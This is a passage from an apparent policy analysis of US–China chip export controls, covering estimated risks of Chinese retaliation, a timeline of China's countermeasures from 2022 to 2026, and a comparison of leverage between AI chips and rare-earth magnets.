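The effect of economic weakness holds up best. The finding that backing helps weak senders also holds up, but it depends on who backs them. When Mertens examined fourteen organisations separately, backing from eleven seemed to reduce the risk of retaliation, but backing from the United Nations did not. Most of those eleven estimates are probably based on only a few cases each.

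Rivalry had no significant effect in either of Mertens's papers. This is surprising if rivals retaliate to protect their reputations, as Drezner's theory suggests. But few episodes involve long-term rivals, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

### What does this imply for the United States and China?

Mertens treats the two economies as roughly equal. The 2022 draft's yes-or-no measure of weakness works badly here, because a slight change in relative size moves the yearly risk from 8.3% to 19.4%. A version of that model that uses the ratio of the two economies is more useful, and gives a yearly risk of 13.6% for equal economies, 9.3 points above the baseline. The coefficients of the later paper's simplest model imply about an 8% chance that an equal target imposes countersanctions within a year.

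The increase above the baseline, 9.3 points, corresponds to Δ*p* for retaliation in the sum from the first section. The invented example there used a much higher figure, 40%. We can't close the gap by multiplying the yearly risk by a number of years, because that would count a countermeasure that lasts three years three times.

These models also suggest that recruiting allies would do little by itself. If the sender's coalition had twice the target's GDP, the yearly risk would fall only from 13.6% to 12.6%. Backing from an international organisation would cut it to 4.9%. The later paper likewise finds no significant benefit when several senders act together outside an institution.

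No organisation seems able to back American chip controls, though. China can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and the United States has kept the World Trade Organization from hearing appeals since 2019. An agreement that China had joined could back restrictions, but only those China had accepted in advance.

China has responded to chip controls with restrictions of its own. A single case can't refute an estimate of 8% or 14%, but there are several reasons to think the estimates are too low for this pair.

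The most important limitation of GDP here is that it is a poor guide to chokepoints. Suppose each side cuts off $1 billion of exports to the other. One side loses consumer goods that it can buy elsewhere for slightly more. The other loses a mineral that factories need to produce $200 billion of goods a year. Trade statistics would show two equal cuts, but the second could do a hundred times more damage. Mertens's measure of trade dependence has the same limitation, because it divides the value of trade by the target's GDP.

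Controlling a chokepoint can help a target retaliate, but it can also protect a sender from retaliation. In 1973 Arab oil exporters restricted supplies to the United States, which had a much larger economy but could not quickly produce more oil. Prices almost quadrupled within months, and the United States responded with diplomacy and energy measures at home rather than countersanctions. The exporters coordinated through an international organisation, and Mertens uses the case to show how such organisations help weak senders. The exporters' control of the oil explains the American restraint at least as well. The later paper acknowledges that, because of chokepoints, a state's power depends on which state it faces, but its statistics rely on overall measures such as GDP.

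TIES is also dated, covering only episodes that began by 2005. A target that lacked the laws and agencies to retaliate then may have them now. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, traces China's present system of economic coercion to a 2015 security law. Medeiros and Polk (2025) argue that American actions prompted China to develop tools similar to those of the United States. Sanctions have also become far more common worldwide. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier.

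Chinese measures are also easy to miss. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese sanctions from 1990 to 2023, found that China did not officially acknowledge 87% of them. For example, it might block fruit from another country and blame pests, which makes the measure harder to challenge under trade rules. TIES relies on news reports, so it probably misses some of these cases.

The large number of trade disputes in TIES has the opposite effect. In Mertens's draft, trade disputes draw more retaliation than most other kinds. Typical examples are disputes over American beef exports to Japan and subsidies for aircraft makers. Both governments have companies at home that want protection, so retaliation can be popular. If security disputes do provoke less retaliation, the averages overstate the risk of retaliation against a chip control.

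The TIES category closest to chip restrictions is disputes over denying strategic materials. Mertens's estimate of retaliation in these disputes is 3 points higher than in miscellaneous disputes, but the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the estimate gives little guidance. TIES doesn't include pure denial, which the target can't end by complying. Retaliation may therefore look to the target like the only way to change the sender's mind.

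The estimates are probably too low for a new American restriction that seriously threatened China's access to compute. China now has the means to retaliate, has already done so over chips, and expects further disputes. The trade disputes would have to inflate the averages a great deal to offset these factors.

A yes-or-no measure also counts a symbolic countersanction the same as a crippling one. The Diplomat's *China's Post-2018 Economic Statecraft* (2025) describes a dataset of 67 Chinese sanctions between 2019 and 2024. China's formal sanctions against the United States and its allies mostly targeted particular people or organisations and were limited in intensity, while its newer export controls can disrupt whole industries. That difference probably matters more for the risk of catastrophe than whether China retaliates at all.

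The models also leave out harm to anyone except the sender. The Japanese research institute JIIA (2026) warns that economic measures the great powers take against each other increasingly harm other states. The Swedish Institute reports that Chinese licensing rules for rare earths, widely seen as retaliation against the United States, delayed supplies to Europe so badly that some firms there had to stop production. It suggests that China may have intended this as a warning to Europe not to coordinate its trade measures with Washington.

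## How has China responded to chip controls since 2022?

China's responses to American chip controls grew stronger for three years and then became much milder. China responded to the first broad controls, in October 2022, with a complaint to the World Trade Organization. When the United States added more in December 2024, China imposed an export ban the next day, and in October 2025 it claimed control over some goods made anywhere in the world with Chinese rare earths. Since a truce that autumn, China has protested new chip controls but has not openly retaliated for them, even after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in November 2026.

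China's slow start makes sense because it still lacked some of the legal tools for retaliation. Its recent restraint is harder to explain and may not last.

### The sequence

In the table, "truce" means the deal that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025.

| Step by the US or an ally | China's response | Delay | Instrument | Suspended later? |
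|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022: first broad chip controls | 12 Dec 2022: complaint to the WTO | 2 months | Trade litigation | – |
| The same controls | 21 May 2023: partial ban on Micron's memory chips | 7 months | Cybersecurity review | No |
| 30 June 2023: Dutch lithography controls | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days | Export licensing | No |
| 17 Oct 2023: tighter chip controls | 20 Oct 2023: licences for graphite | 3 days | Export licensing | No |
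| 2 Dec 2024: more controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | 3 Dec 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 1 day | Export ban | Yes, until 27 Jan 2027 |
| 4 Feb 2025: new tariffs | 4 Feb 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals | Same day | Export licensing | No |
| 2 Apr 2025: much higher tariffs | 4 Apr 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 days | Export licensing | Not in the truce |
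| 29 Sept 2025: "50% rule" on subsidiaries | 9 Oct 2025: rare-earth rules that reach abroad | 10 days | Export licensing, company blacklist | Rare-earth rules, until 10 Jan 2027 |
| 30 Sept 2025: Dutch order on Nexperia | 4 Oct 2025: ban on exports from its Chinese operations | 4 days | Export ban on one company | Partly, through exemptions |
| May 2026: chip controls on Chinese firms' overseas units | 4 June 2026: protest | Weeks | Statement | – |
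| Late 2025 to mid-2026: telecom and import curbs | 5 Aug 2026: drone controls and other measures | Months | Licensing, blacklist, security review | No |
| No stated trigger | 16 Oct 2026: draft controls on AI technology | – | Technology export catalogue | Still a draft |
| 16 Nov 2026: remote-access rule | 17 Nov 2026: threat of countermeasures | 1 day | Statement | – |

A short delay between two measures does not prove that the first caused the second. Chinese officials sometimes name the American measure they are responding to, but at other times they deny any link.

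### From licences to a ban

Until 2023, China mostly punished other countries by quietly blocking their exports, such as Norwegian salmon and Australian barley. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes how China then learned to withhold its own exports.

China's first target was Micron, the American memory maker. In May 2023, after a seven-week security review, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the company. That summer the commerce ministry began to require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It added graphite in October 2023 and antimony, a metal with many military uses, in September 2024. Exports continued, though some importers struggled to get licences. Carnegie concludes that Chinese officials used the licences to learn where the minerals went and which industries needed them.

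Chinese officials were developing the legal basis for export restrictions at the same time. A 2020 law already let China take countermeasures against countries that "abuse" export controls, and apply its own controls abroad, but the law was vague. Detailed regulations took effect on 1 December 2024. The United States announced new chip controls the next day, and China announced its minerals ban the day after that. Such a ban takes more than a day to design, so officials had probably prepared it earlier and were waiting for an occasion to use it.

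The ban stopped exports to American military users of all dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. It also stopped nearly all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (such as synthetic diamond) to the United States, and tightened checks on graphite. China tried to stop third countries from passing the minerals on to the United States.

China's next two rounds of export controls, in February and April 2025, responded to US tariffs, so they are weak evidence of what chip controls provoke on their own. The April round proved especially powerful because it required licences to export rare earths, and the United States depends heavily on China for these metals, which are used in strong magnets.

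### The October 2025 rules

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. This "50% rule" stopped blacklisted Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry issued its widest export controls yet.

According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, China's commerce ministry added five more rare earths to its export control list, along with the equipment and know-how for mining and refining them and for making magnets. It also restricted advanced lithium batteries, their materials and additional superhard materials. It blacklisted 14 foreign organisations, including TechInsights, a Canadian firm whose teardowns of Huawei chips had exposed gaps in the American controls.

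The most ambitious rule applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the company had made them with Chinese rare-earth technology. A $10,000 magnet assembly containing $10 of Chinese rare earths could need a licence. The ministry would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, and would decide case by case on uses in advanced chips or in AI with potential military applications.

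Much of this copied American practice. Like the American controls, the Chinese rules applied to foreign goods and included a 50% test for subsidiaries. According to South Korean media reports cited by Geopolitechs, China had tried a less formal version that spring, when it sent letters telling Korean manufacturers not to supply the US military with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths.

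Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman gave two reasons for the October rules: the diversion of Chinese materials to military users and the American rule of 29 September.

Chinese commentators were more forthcoming. Ren Yi, a popular blogger, called the 50% rule a betrayal because it came two weeks after trade talks in Madrid and ten days after a call between the two presidents. He said China's response would train the American government not to impose sanctions during negotiations, as a burn teaches a child to fear fire. This is the deterrence motive from the previous section, but it is Ren's reading and not an official one.

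The 50% rule was one of several US actions that antagonized China. In the same weeks, the United States also blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies, prepared port fees on Chinese ships and imposed sanctions on refineries that bought Iranian oil, so one chip-related rule does not fully explain China's response.

These events overlapped with a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips based in the Netherlands. On 30 September the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's decisions, saying it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips, from exporting them, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The owner was already on the American list, so the 50% rule would have covered Nexperia too, but the Dutch government denied acting under American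 pressure.

This round ended with a truce in which the United States suspended the 50% rule for a year, and China suspended the October rare-earth rules and the mineral clause of the December 2024 ban. Most of the rule that had caused the greatest alarm never took effect, because its controls on foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December 2025. China also exempted Nexperia's chips for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

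### Restraint over chips, but not over everything

China continued to retaliate after the truce. In May 2026 the United States moved to close a loophole that let Chinese companies' overseas units obtain advanced chips. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reported a protest from China's commerce ministry, but the ministry imposed no new restrictions in response. On 5 August, however, it announced a package of measures to counter American restrictions on Chinese telecom companies, testing laboratories, drones, routers, robots and power inverters.

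China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that, as part of the package, China began to review every export of drones and drone parts to the United States case by case, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and suspended some factory inspections by American certifiers. It also banned dealings with six American organisations for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. The ministry called its measures "overall restrained" and threatened more if the United States added restrictions.

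On 16 October China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need licences. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least two trillion parameters (the values that training adjusts) could need licences, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Some AI chip designs would also need licences.

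The draft would still allow a lot of business. Foreigners could use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad could qualify for automatic licences. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October.

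The draft looks more like an attempt to protect valuable technology than retaliation, because it applies to every destination, is open to comment and spares the main ways in which foreigners use Chinese AI. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees it as a response to Western rules on AI and other technology. The commerce ministry calls it routine and says it targets no country, but this denial is weak evidence, since governments often describe retaliation as a security measure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models as early as July. Whatever their purpose, the controls would give China another export it could withhold once they are in force.

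### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the United States made its largest move since the truce, a rule that took effect three days later. It covers chips that Chinese companies rent and countries through which smugglers might send chips.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a high risk that chips sent to these five countries will end up elsewhere. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if exporters meet reporting requirements. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

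The other main part is the licence requirement, described in the first section, for chips going to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so the threshold is roughly

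$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

That many H100s would have cost about $26 million at the chip's 2022 price and are a small fraction of what the largest AI projects use, so the rule covers far more than the biggest training runs. But it doesn't stop all serious work. In 100 days at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which exceeds the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling in the treaty proposal described in the first section but is only about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company might also rent smaller amounts from several data centres that have no links to each other.

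Three provisions soften or delay the effect of the licence requirement. Officials will judge applications case by case, and the requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on shopping sites and social media. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

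The rule could still do China a lot of damage because it threatens access to both rented data centres abroad and smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the rented data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

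### A threat, then an extension

China's government responded on 17 November to the US rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. The commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". Both ministries said it went against understandings between the two presidents, who met in Shenzhen the same week.

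China could then have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, the commerce ministry extended the suspension on 24 November, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January 2027. The clause barring exports to American military users stays in force, as it did throughout the truce.

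Two later events do not change this picture. On 30 November China announced export controls on parts and technology for legged robots, effective from 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes only security reasons, such as the robots' use in reconnaissance. If the controls are retaliation at all, they match the American curbs on imported robots more closely than they match the chip rule. On 3 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a hearing in Congress with Nvidia's chief executive. The spokeswoman replied that China's position on chip controls was consistent (Beijing News 新京报, 2026), and announced nothing new.

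As of 5 December, China had threatened to retaliate for the rule but had not done so. The measure of retaliation in Mertens's 2022 draft includes threats, so China's threat would still count.

Several deadlines could change the situation:

- In December, Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity should also end by the new year and could bring more tariffs.
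- On 10 January 2027 the truce expires, along with China's suspension of the October 2025 rules. The two governments had already moved this date back from 10 November, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did not promise a broader deal by then.
- On 27 January the suspension of the minerals ban expires.
- On 17 February existing data centres reach their deadline for licences.

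### Why retaliate in 2025 and wait in 2026?

Official statements explain why China retaliates but seldom why it waits. Xinhua's report of the November extension, for example, gives dates but no reason. Most explanations for waiting come from analysts. One of them, Zhou Mi, works at a research academy under the commerce ministry, so his views are close to official thinking but are not official policy.

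Tariffs explain the timing of two rounds of retaliation in early 2025, but they are not necessary for a strong response. China imposed the minerals ban in December 2024 and the broad rules of October 2025 after new US export controls. Tariffs may now do more to restrain China, because the truce lowered them and retaliating could end that relief.

China's responses grew between 2022 and 2024 because its legal tools became ready to use. In 2026 it still had every tool it had used before, so its restraint that year must have another cause.

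Several analysts link China's restraint to the leaders' political schedules. The Straits Times notes that Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, where he is expected to win a fourth term. But upcoming summits alone haven't prevented retaliation. China issued the October 2025 rules three weeks before Xi met Trump in Busan, and the August 2026 package seven weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. An approaching summit can also encourage retaliation, because each side wants something to trade away.

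China's responses fit better with how many firms a measure affects, and how soon. The 50% rule immediately affected the subsidiaries of every listed Chinese company. The American package of December 2024 blacklisted 140 organisations, most of them Chinese. By contrast, China responded to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 with a protest. That rule would not have applied for months, and the United States never enforced it. Zhou told The Straits Times that China's response to the remote-access rule would depend on its effect on Chinese enterprises.

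A comparison of the two most similar episodes narrows down the explanation:

| | 50% rule, September 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce in force? | Yes | Yes |
| Trump–Xi meeting | A month later | The same week |
| Chinese legal tools ready? | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese companies affected | Subsidiaries of all listed companies | Heavy users of rented AI chips |
| Main effect | Immediate | Partly delayed until February 2027 |
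| China's response | Worldwide rare-earth rules in ten days | Threat in one day, then an extended pause |

The first and third rows are the same, so neither a truce nor ready tools can explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the reach and speed of the rule, the party congress, and what China now stands to lose, but two episodes are too few to distinguish between them.

China may also be responding to Trump's attitude. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, resigned in November and returned after Trump lobbied for him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, thinks this reassured China that Trump still believes in selling it technology, and that China may have announced the extension early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University doesn't think the extension was a reward. He thinks China is keeping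 the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining what he calls a "re-escalation switch". There is no evidence that Huang's return and the extension were connected.

Some Chinese observers suggest that American agencies act without the president's full support, which would be a reason to appeal to Trump directly. Zhou said that China is being patient because different agencies have "different practices". That reading is doubtful for this rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, and the Treasury secretary also negotiates the truce. The rule also counts against Ren Yi's idea that retaliation would train the United States, because it is a major new chip control issued 13 months after the October 2025 rules.

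The coming months should help show what drives China's responses. If it is immediate harm to companies, retaliation should become more likely around 17 February, when data centres may have to cut off Chinese customers. If Xi's political calendar matters more, China should hold back even then, and probably until after the congress.

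## Who has more leverage, chip suppliers or mineral suppliers?

In a dispute that lasts months, China probably has more leverage over the United States through rare-earth magnets than the United States has over China through AI chips. A car factory can stop within weeks if it runs out of magnets, while a data centre that can't get new chips keeps running on its old ones. Over many years the advantage probably shifts to the chip suppliers, because refineries and magnet factories are easier to copy than the machines that make advanced chips. But companies outside China are adding magnet capacity slowly, so China's leverage could last into the 2030s.

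### How trade networks become weapons

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global trade often creates lasting inequality between states, because economic networks tend to form around a few hubs. Many political scientists had expected trade to make states depend on one another roughly equally.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. A newcomer usually gains most by connecting to a node that already has many ties, so well-connected nodes grow faster than others. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, had about 500 users in 1977 and some 11,000 by 2016. The banks built it to save money, not to give any government power, but they came to depend on it.

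A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require suitable laws and agencies. The United States, for example, could spy on much of the world's internet traffic through American companies, but it had no legal means of ordering those companies to cut other states off.

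China's mineral controls fit this account, since China first used its new export licences to gather information and only later to cut off supplies.

Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to create a chokepoint, and that being the largest supplier is not enough. Farrell and Newman cite today's oil market as one without a chokepoint, because it has too many sellers for any one state to control.

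Using a chokepoint also gives other states a reason to escape it. They can withdraw from the network, build a replacement or find a hub of their own to use in return. Farrell and Newman think the United States prompted China to reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers when it cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from its suppliers in 2018. A chokepoint's value therefore depends on how long it takes other states to escape it, as well as on market share.

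### A way to compare leverage

A rough measure of leverage is the harm a state can do before its target finds a substitute, minus the harm it does to itself:

$$L = cT - K$$

Here *c* is the target's monthly cost, *T* is the number of months until the target finds a substitute, and *K* is the sender's total cost over those months.

For magnets, *c* could be very large. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets, which are formed by pressing and heating metal powder. It estimates that China's rare-earth controls, including the suspended October 2025 rules, would put more than $1.5 trillion of American output at risk each year, or more than $125 billion a month, if China enforced them in full. The figure is high because magnets are a cheap part of expensive goods. According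 to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value.

For the same reason, *K* is small for China. Chinese customs recorded 353 tonnes of magnet exports to the United States in June 2025, according to *China's Rare Earth Magnet Exports to the US Surge in June 2025*. At an assumed price of $100 a kilogram, those exports would be worth about $35 million.

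Estimates of *T* vary. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, said in Schneider and Ottinger's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), a ChinaTalk newsletter interview, that a serious effort could start substantial rare-earth production in one to two years. The example below uses 18 months, which is optimistic for the United States.

The costs of withholding chips are harder to measure. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%, and *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) puts the American and allied share of chipmaking equipment at roughly 90%. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. GDN Online reported that Nvidia expected to lose $15 billion in revenue. If that sum covers a year, Chinese companies went without $1.25 billion of chips a month.

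Those companies kept their money, so they lost only what the chips would have earned them above the purchase price. If the chips were worth twice their price, *c* is also $1.25 billion. The example assumes China needs five years to find a substitute. The American cost could be close to zero if Nvidia can sell chips made with the same factory capacity to other customers, or as much as $75 billion if it can't.

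| | China withholds magnets from the US | The US withholds H20s from China |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost to the target (*c*) | Up to $125 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Months to a substitute (*T*) | 18 | 60 |
| Sender's own cost (*K*) | $0.6 billion | $0–75 billion |
| Leverage (*L*) | Up to $2,249 billion | $0–75 billion |

The magnet figure is a ceiling that no real dispute would reach. Companies would draw on stocks, save magnets for their most valuable products and redesign others, and a company that doesn't build a car also doesn't pay for its steel. A more useful question is how much of the threatened output China would have to stop to match the highest figure for chips. The answer is

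$$\frac{75 + 0.6}{125 \times 18} \approx 3.4\%$$

That break-even share is low, but it depends on how many chips China would otherwise buy. The H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip. If open access to better chips were worth ten times as much to China, the break-even share would rise to about 33%, and the comparison would be much less certain.

The magnet cut-off would also do its damage sooner. Even at the 3.4% break-even point, it would cost the United States nearly $13 billion in the first three months, while the chip restriction would cost China less than $4 billion. The gap in those months is probably wider, because China's losses would grow over time as its old chips wear out and rivals get newer ones. A government facing an election or a summit is likely to care more about the next three months than about losses in the fifth year.

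Money is also a poor measure of how much a government values chips if it expects AI to decide military power. Such a government might accept large losses to get them, or to avoid depending on a rival for them. The comparison is therefore a better guide to who can win concessions than to whether denying chips succeeds.

### The magnet shortage of 2025

China's licensing rules of April 2025 tested its leverage. Exports of the seven restricted rare earths and magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May. According to Fortune (2025), a European association of car-parts suppliers said in early June that companies had filed hundreds of licence applications and that Chinese officials seemed to have approved only about a quarter.

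Ford stopped production of its Explorer SUV in Chicago for a week in May. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, later described the supply of magnets as "hand-to-mouth", according to Fortune (2025). Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reports that Ford had brought forward a planned week of downtime, so it may have lost less output than the stoppage suggests. In Japan, Suzuki suspended production of the Swift and expected a partial restart on 13 June, according to AutoTechInsight's *Suzuki halts production of Swift models*. Several European parts plants also stopped, according to Particle.news' *China's Rare Earth Export Controls Halt Auto Production Worldwide*.

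These losses were tiny compared with the IEA's worst case, partly because China slowed its exports but didn't stop them. They still got Washington's attention. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, said in the ChinaTalk interview that the White House had proved very sensitive to any disruption of car production.

In June the two governments agreed on a framework to restart shipments. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States promised to stop trying to revoke Chinese students' visas, while China's public statement did not explicitly mention American access to rare earths. Magnet exports to the United States rose anyway, from about 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June.

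The American government made its concession on chips in July, when it told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales to China. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to Malay Mail (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025) reports that he later described it as an offer to lift the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets. Democrats on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party objected in a letter that the deal would make security controls look negotiable, and quoted the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calling the controls a "negotiating chip" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

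It is less clear that the magnet shortage caused the United States to allow H20 sales. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, and its chief executive had met Trump a few days before the announcement. Most of the rise in magnet exports also came before this concession. In December 2025, with the trade truce in force, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. The shortage may have helped Trump justify a sale he was already inclined to allow.

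China gave up less than the United States did. It issued more licences but kept the licensing system, so it could slow exports again at any time. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* finds that American imports had not returned to their 2024 levels by early 2026. In November 2025, magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11% lower. In the eight months after the restrictions began, the United States received 17 tons of yttrium, which aircraft-engine makers use in heat-resistant coatings, down from 333 tons in the eight months before.

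The October 2025 truce is better evidence of China's leverage, because the United States suspended its 50% rule only a month after issuing it. Even Camba, who thinks China's advantage is temporary, says China secured this pause by threatening American industry.

### Can China now deter new controls?

CSIS concludes that China's rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using tariffs, sanctions and export controls. Xiong and Weiss (2026), in *How China Found Its Most Potent Weapon*, likewise say that China used its near monopoly to push back effectively in the trade war. Combs (2025), in *Security Holism*, testimony to a congressional commission, explains that China relies on mineral controls because they seriously harm other countries while doing little harm to China. Tariffs, by comparison, hurt consumers and producers in both countries, and Chinese sanctions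 on American arms makers hurt hardly anyone.

Leverage also depends on which side can tolerate more economic pain. Miller argued that China usually can, because its political system lets leaders ignore short-term falls in living standards. McGuire replied that the United States had not used its strongest options. He said it could require a licence for every chip sent to China that was made with a 14-nanometre process or better, including chips inside phones and computers, and offer to drop the requirement if China dropped its own. Miller doubted that China would believe the threat, because carrying it out would disrupt the world's smartphone supply.

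China can, at best, only partly deter American chip controls. The United States tightened them again in May and November 2026, although China still had all the mineral restrictions it needed to retaliate. But nobody outside the government can count the controls that American officials considered and dropped for fear of another magnet shortage, so the published rules probably make deterrence look weaker than it is.

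Camba makes the most detailed case that China's advantage will fade. Each time China withholds minerals, prices rise and governments pay for new mines and refineries, so the next threat is weaker. American chips, by contrast, improve with each generation, so competitors have to keep catching up. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* takes a similar view of the minerals.

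Camba is probably right that advanced chipmaking is harder to copy, but parts of the argument are weak:

- Camba says smuggling is too small to make up for the controls, citing an estimate that the chips smuggled in 2024 amounted to 6–10% of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's later estimate, covering everything up to the end of 2025, is about a third.
- Camba argues that a mineral ban also hurts Chinese manufacturers, because traders hoard and domestic prices rise. But Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026), citing the IEA, reports that some heavy rare earths cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. That gap gives Chinese manufacturers an advantage.
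- In Camba's account, Chinese purchases help pay for the next generation of American chips. That works only while the United States keeps selling to China, so a strict ban would give up the benefit.

Jordan Schneider, who hosted the ChinaTalk interview, remarked that people who think chip controls merely push China to make its own chips should also expect mineral controls to push other countries to refine their own rare earths. Anyone who expects only one of these outcomes has to show that the technology it requires is much easier to build than the other.

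### How quickly is new supply arriving?

Other countries have made the most progress in mining, where China was already weakest. The IEA compares what existing operations outside China will produce in 2035, including their planned expansions, with what countries outside China will need:

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing operations would meet |
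|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% |
| Refining | 91% | About 25% |
| Magnet making | 94% | Well below 20% |

New projects would narrow these gaps but not close them. Even if companies build everything they have announced, magnet makers outside China will be able to use only about a third of the rare earths mined outside China. Much of the rest might still go to China for processing. The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years.

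China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. The IEA expects it to fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects finish on time. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide outside China. Dysprosium is one of the heavy rare earths that magnet makers add to improve performance, and it is among the hardest to replace.

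The American government has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth projects, according to CSIS. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for ten years to protect it from cheap Chinese supply. The department also promised to buy all the magnets from a new MP factory for ten years. In 2025 the United States produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals, its most in decades, but that met only a third of its consumption, and 71% of its imports came from China.

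Gold (2026), in *Rare Earth Production in the US Shows Signs of Life*, suggests that China may have used its leverage too aggressively. However, Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* counts more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed magnet projects in the United States but finds weak domestic demand for their output. A Pentagon rule will bar defence companies from using Chinese rare earths and magnets from 1 January 2027, so they will need other suppliers. CSIS doubted in the spring that new factories would be ready in time.

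China can also slow its competitors down. It restricts exports of rare-earth processing equipment, and some magnet-making machines have only one supplier outside China, which charges over ten times the Chinese price, according to IEA findings cited in Global Rift. On 22 June 2026, China put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, another company with large government backing, on its export blacklist. FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026) says neither company reported immediate disruption, but the blacklisting could scare off investors and suppliers in other countries.

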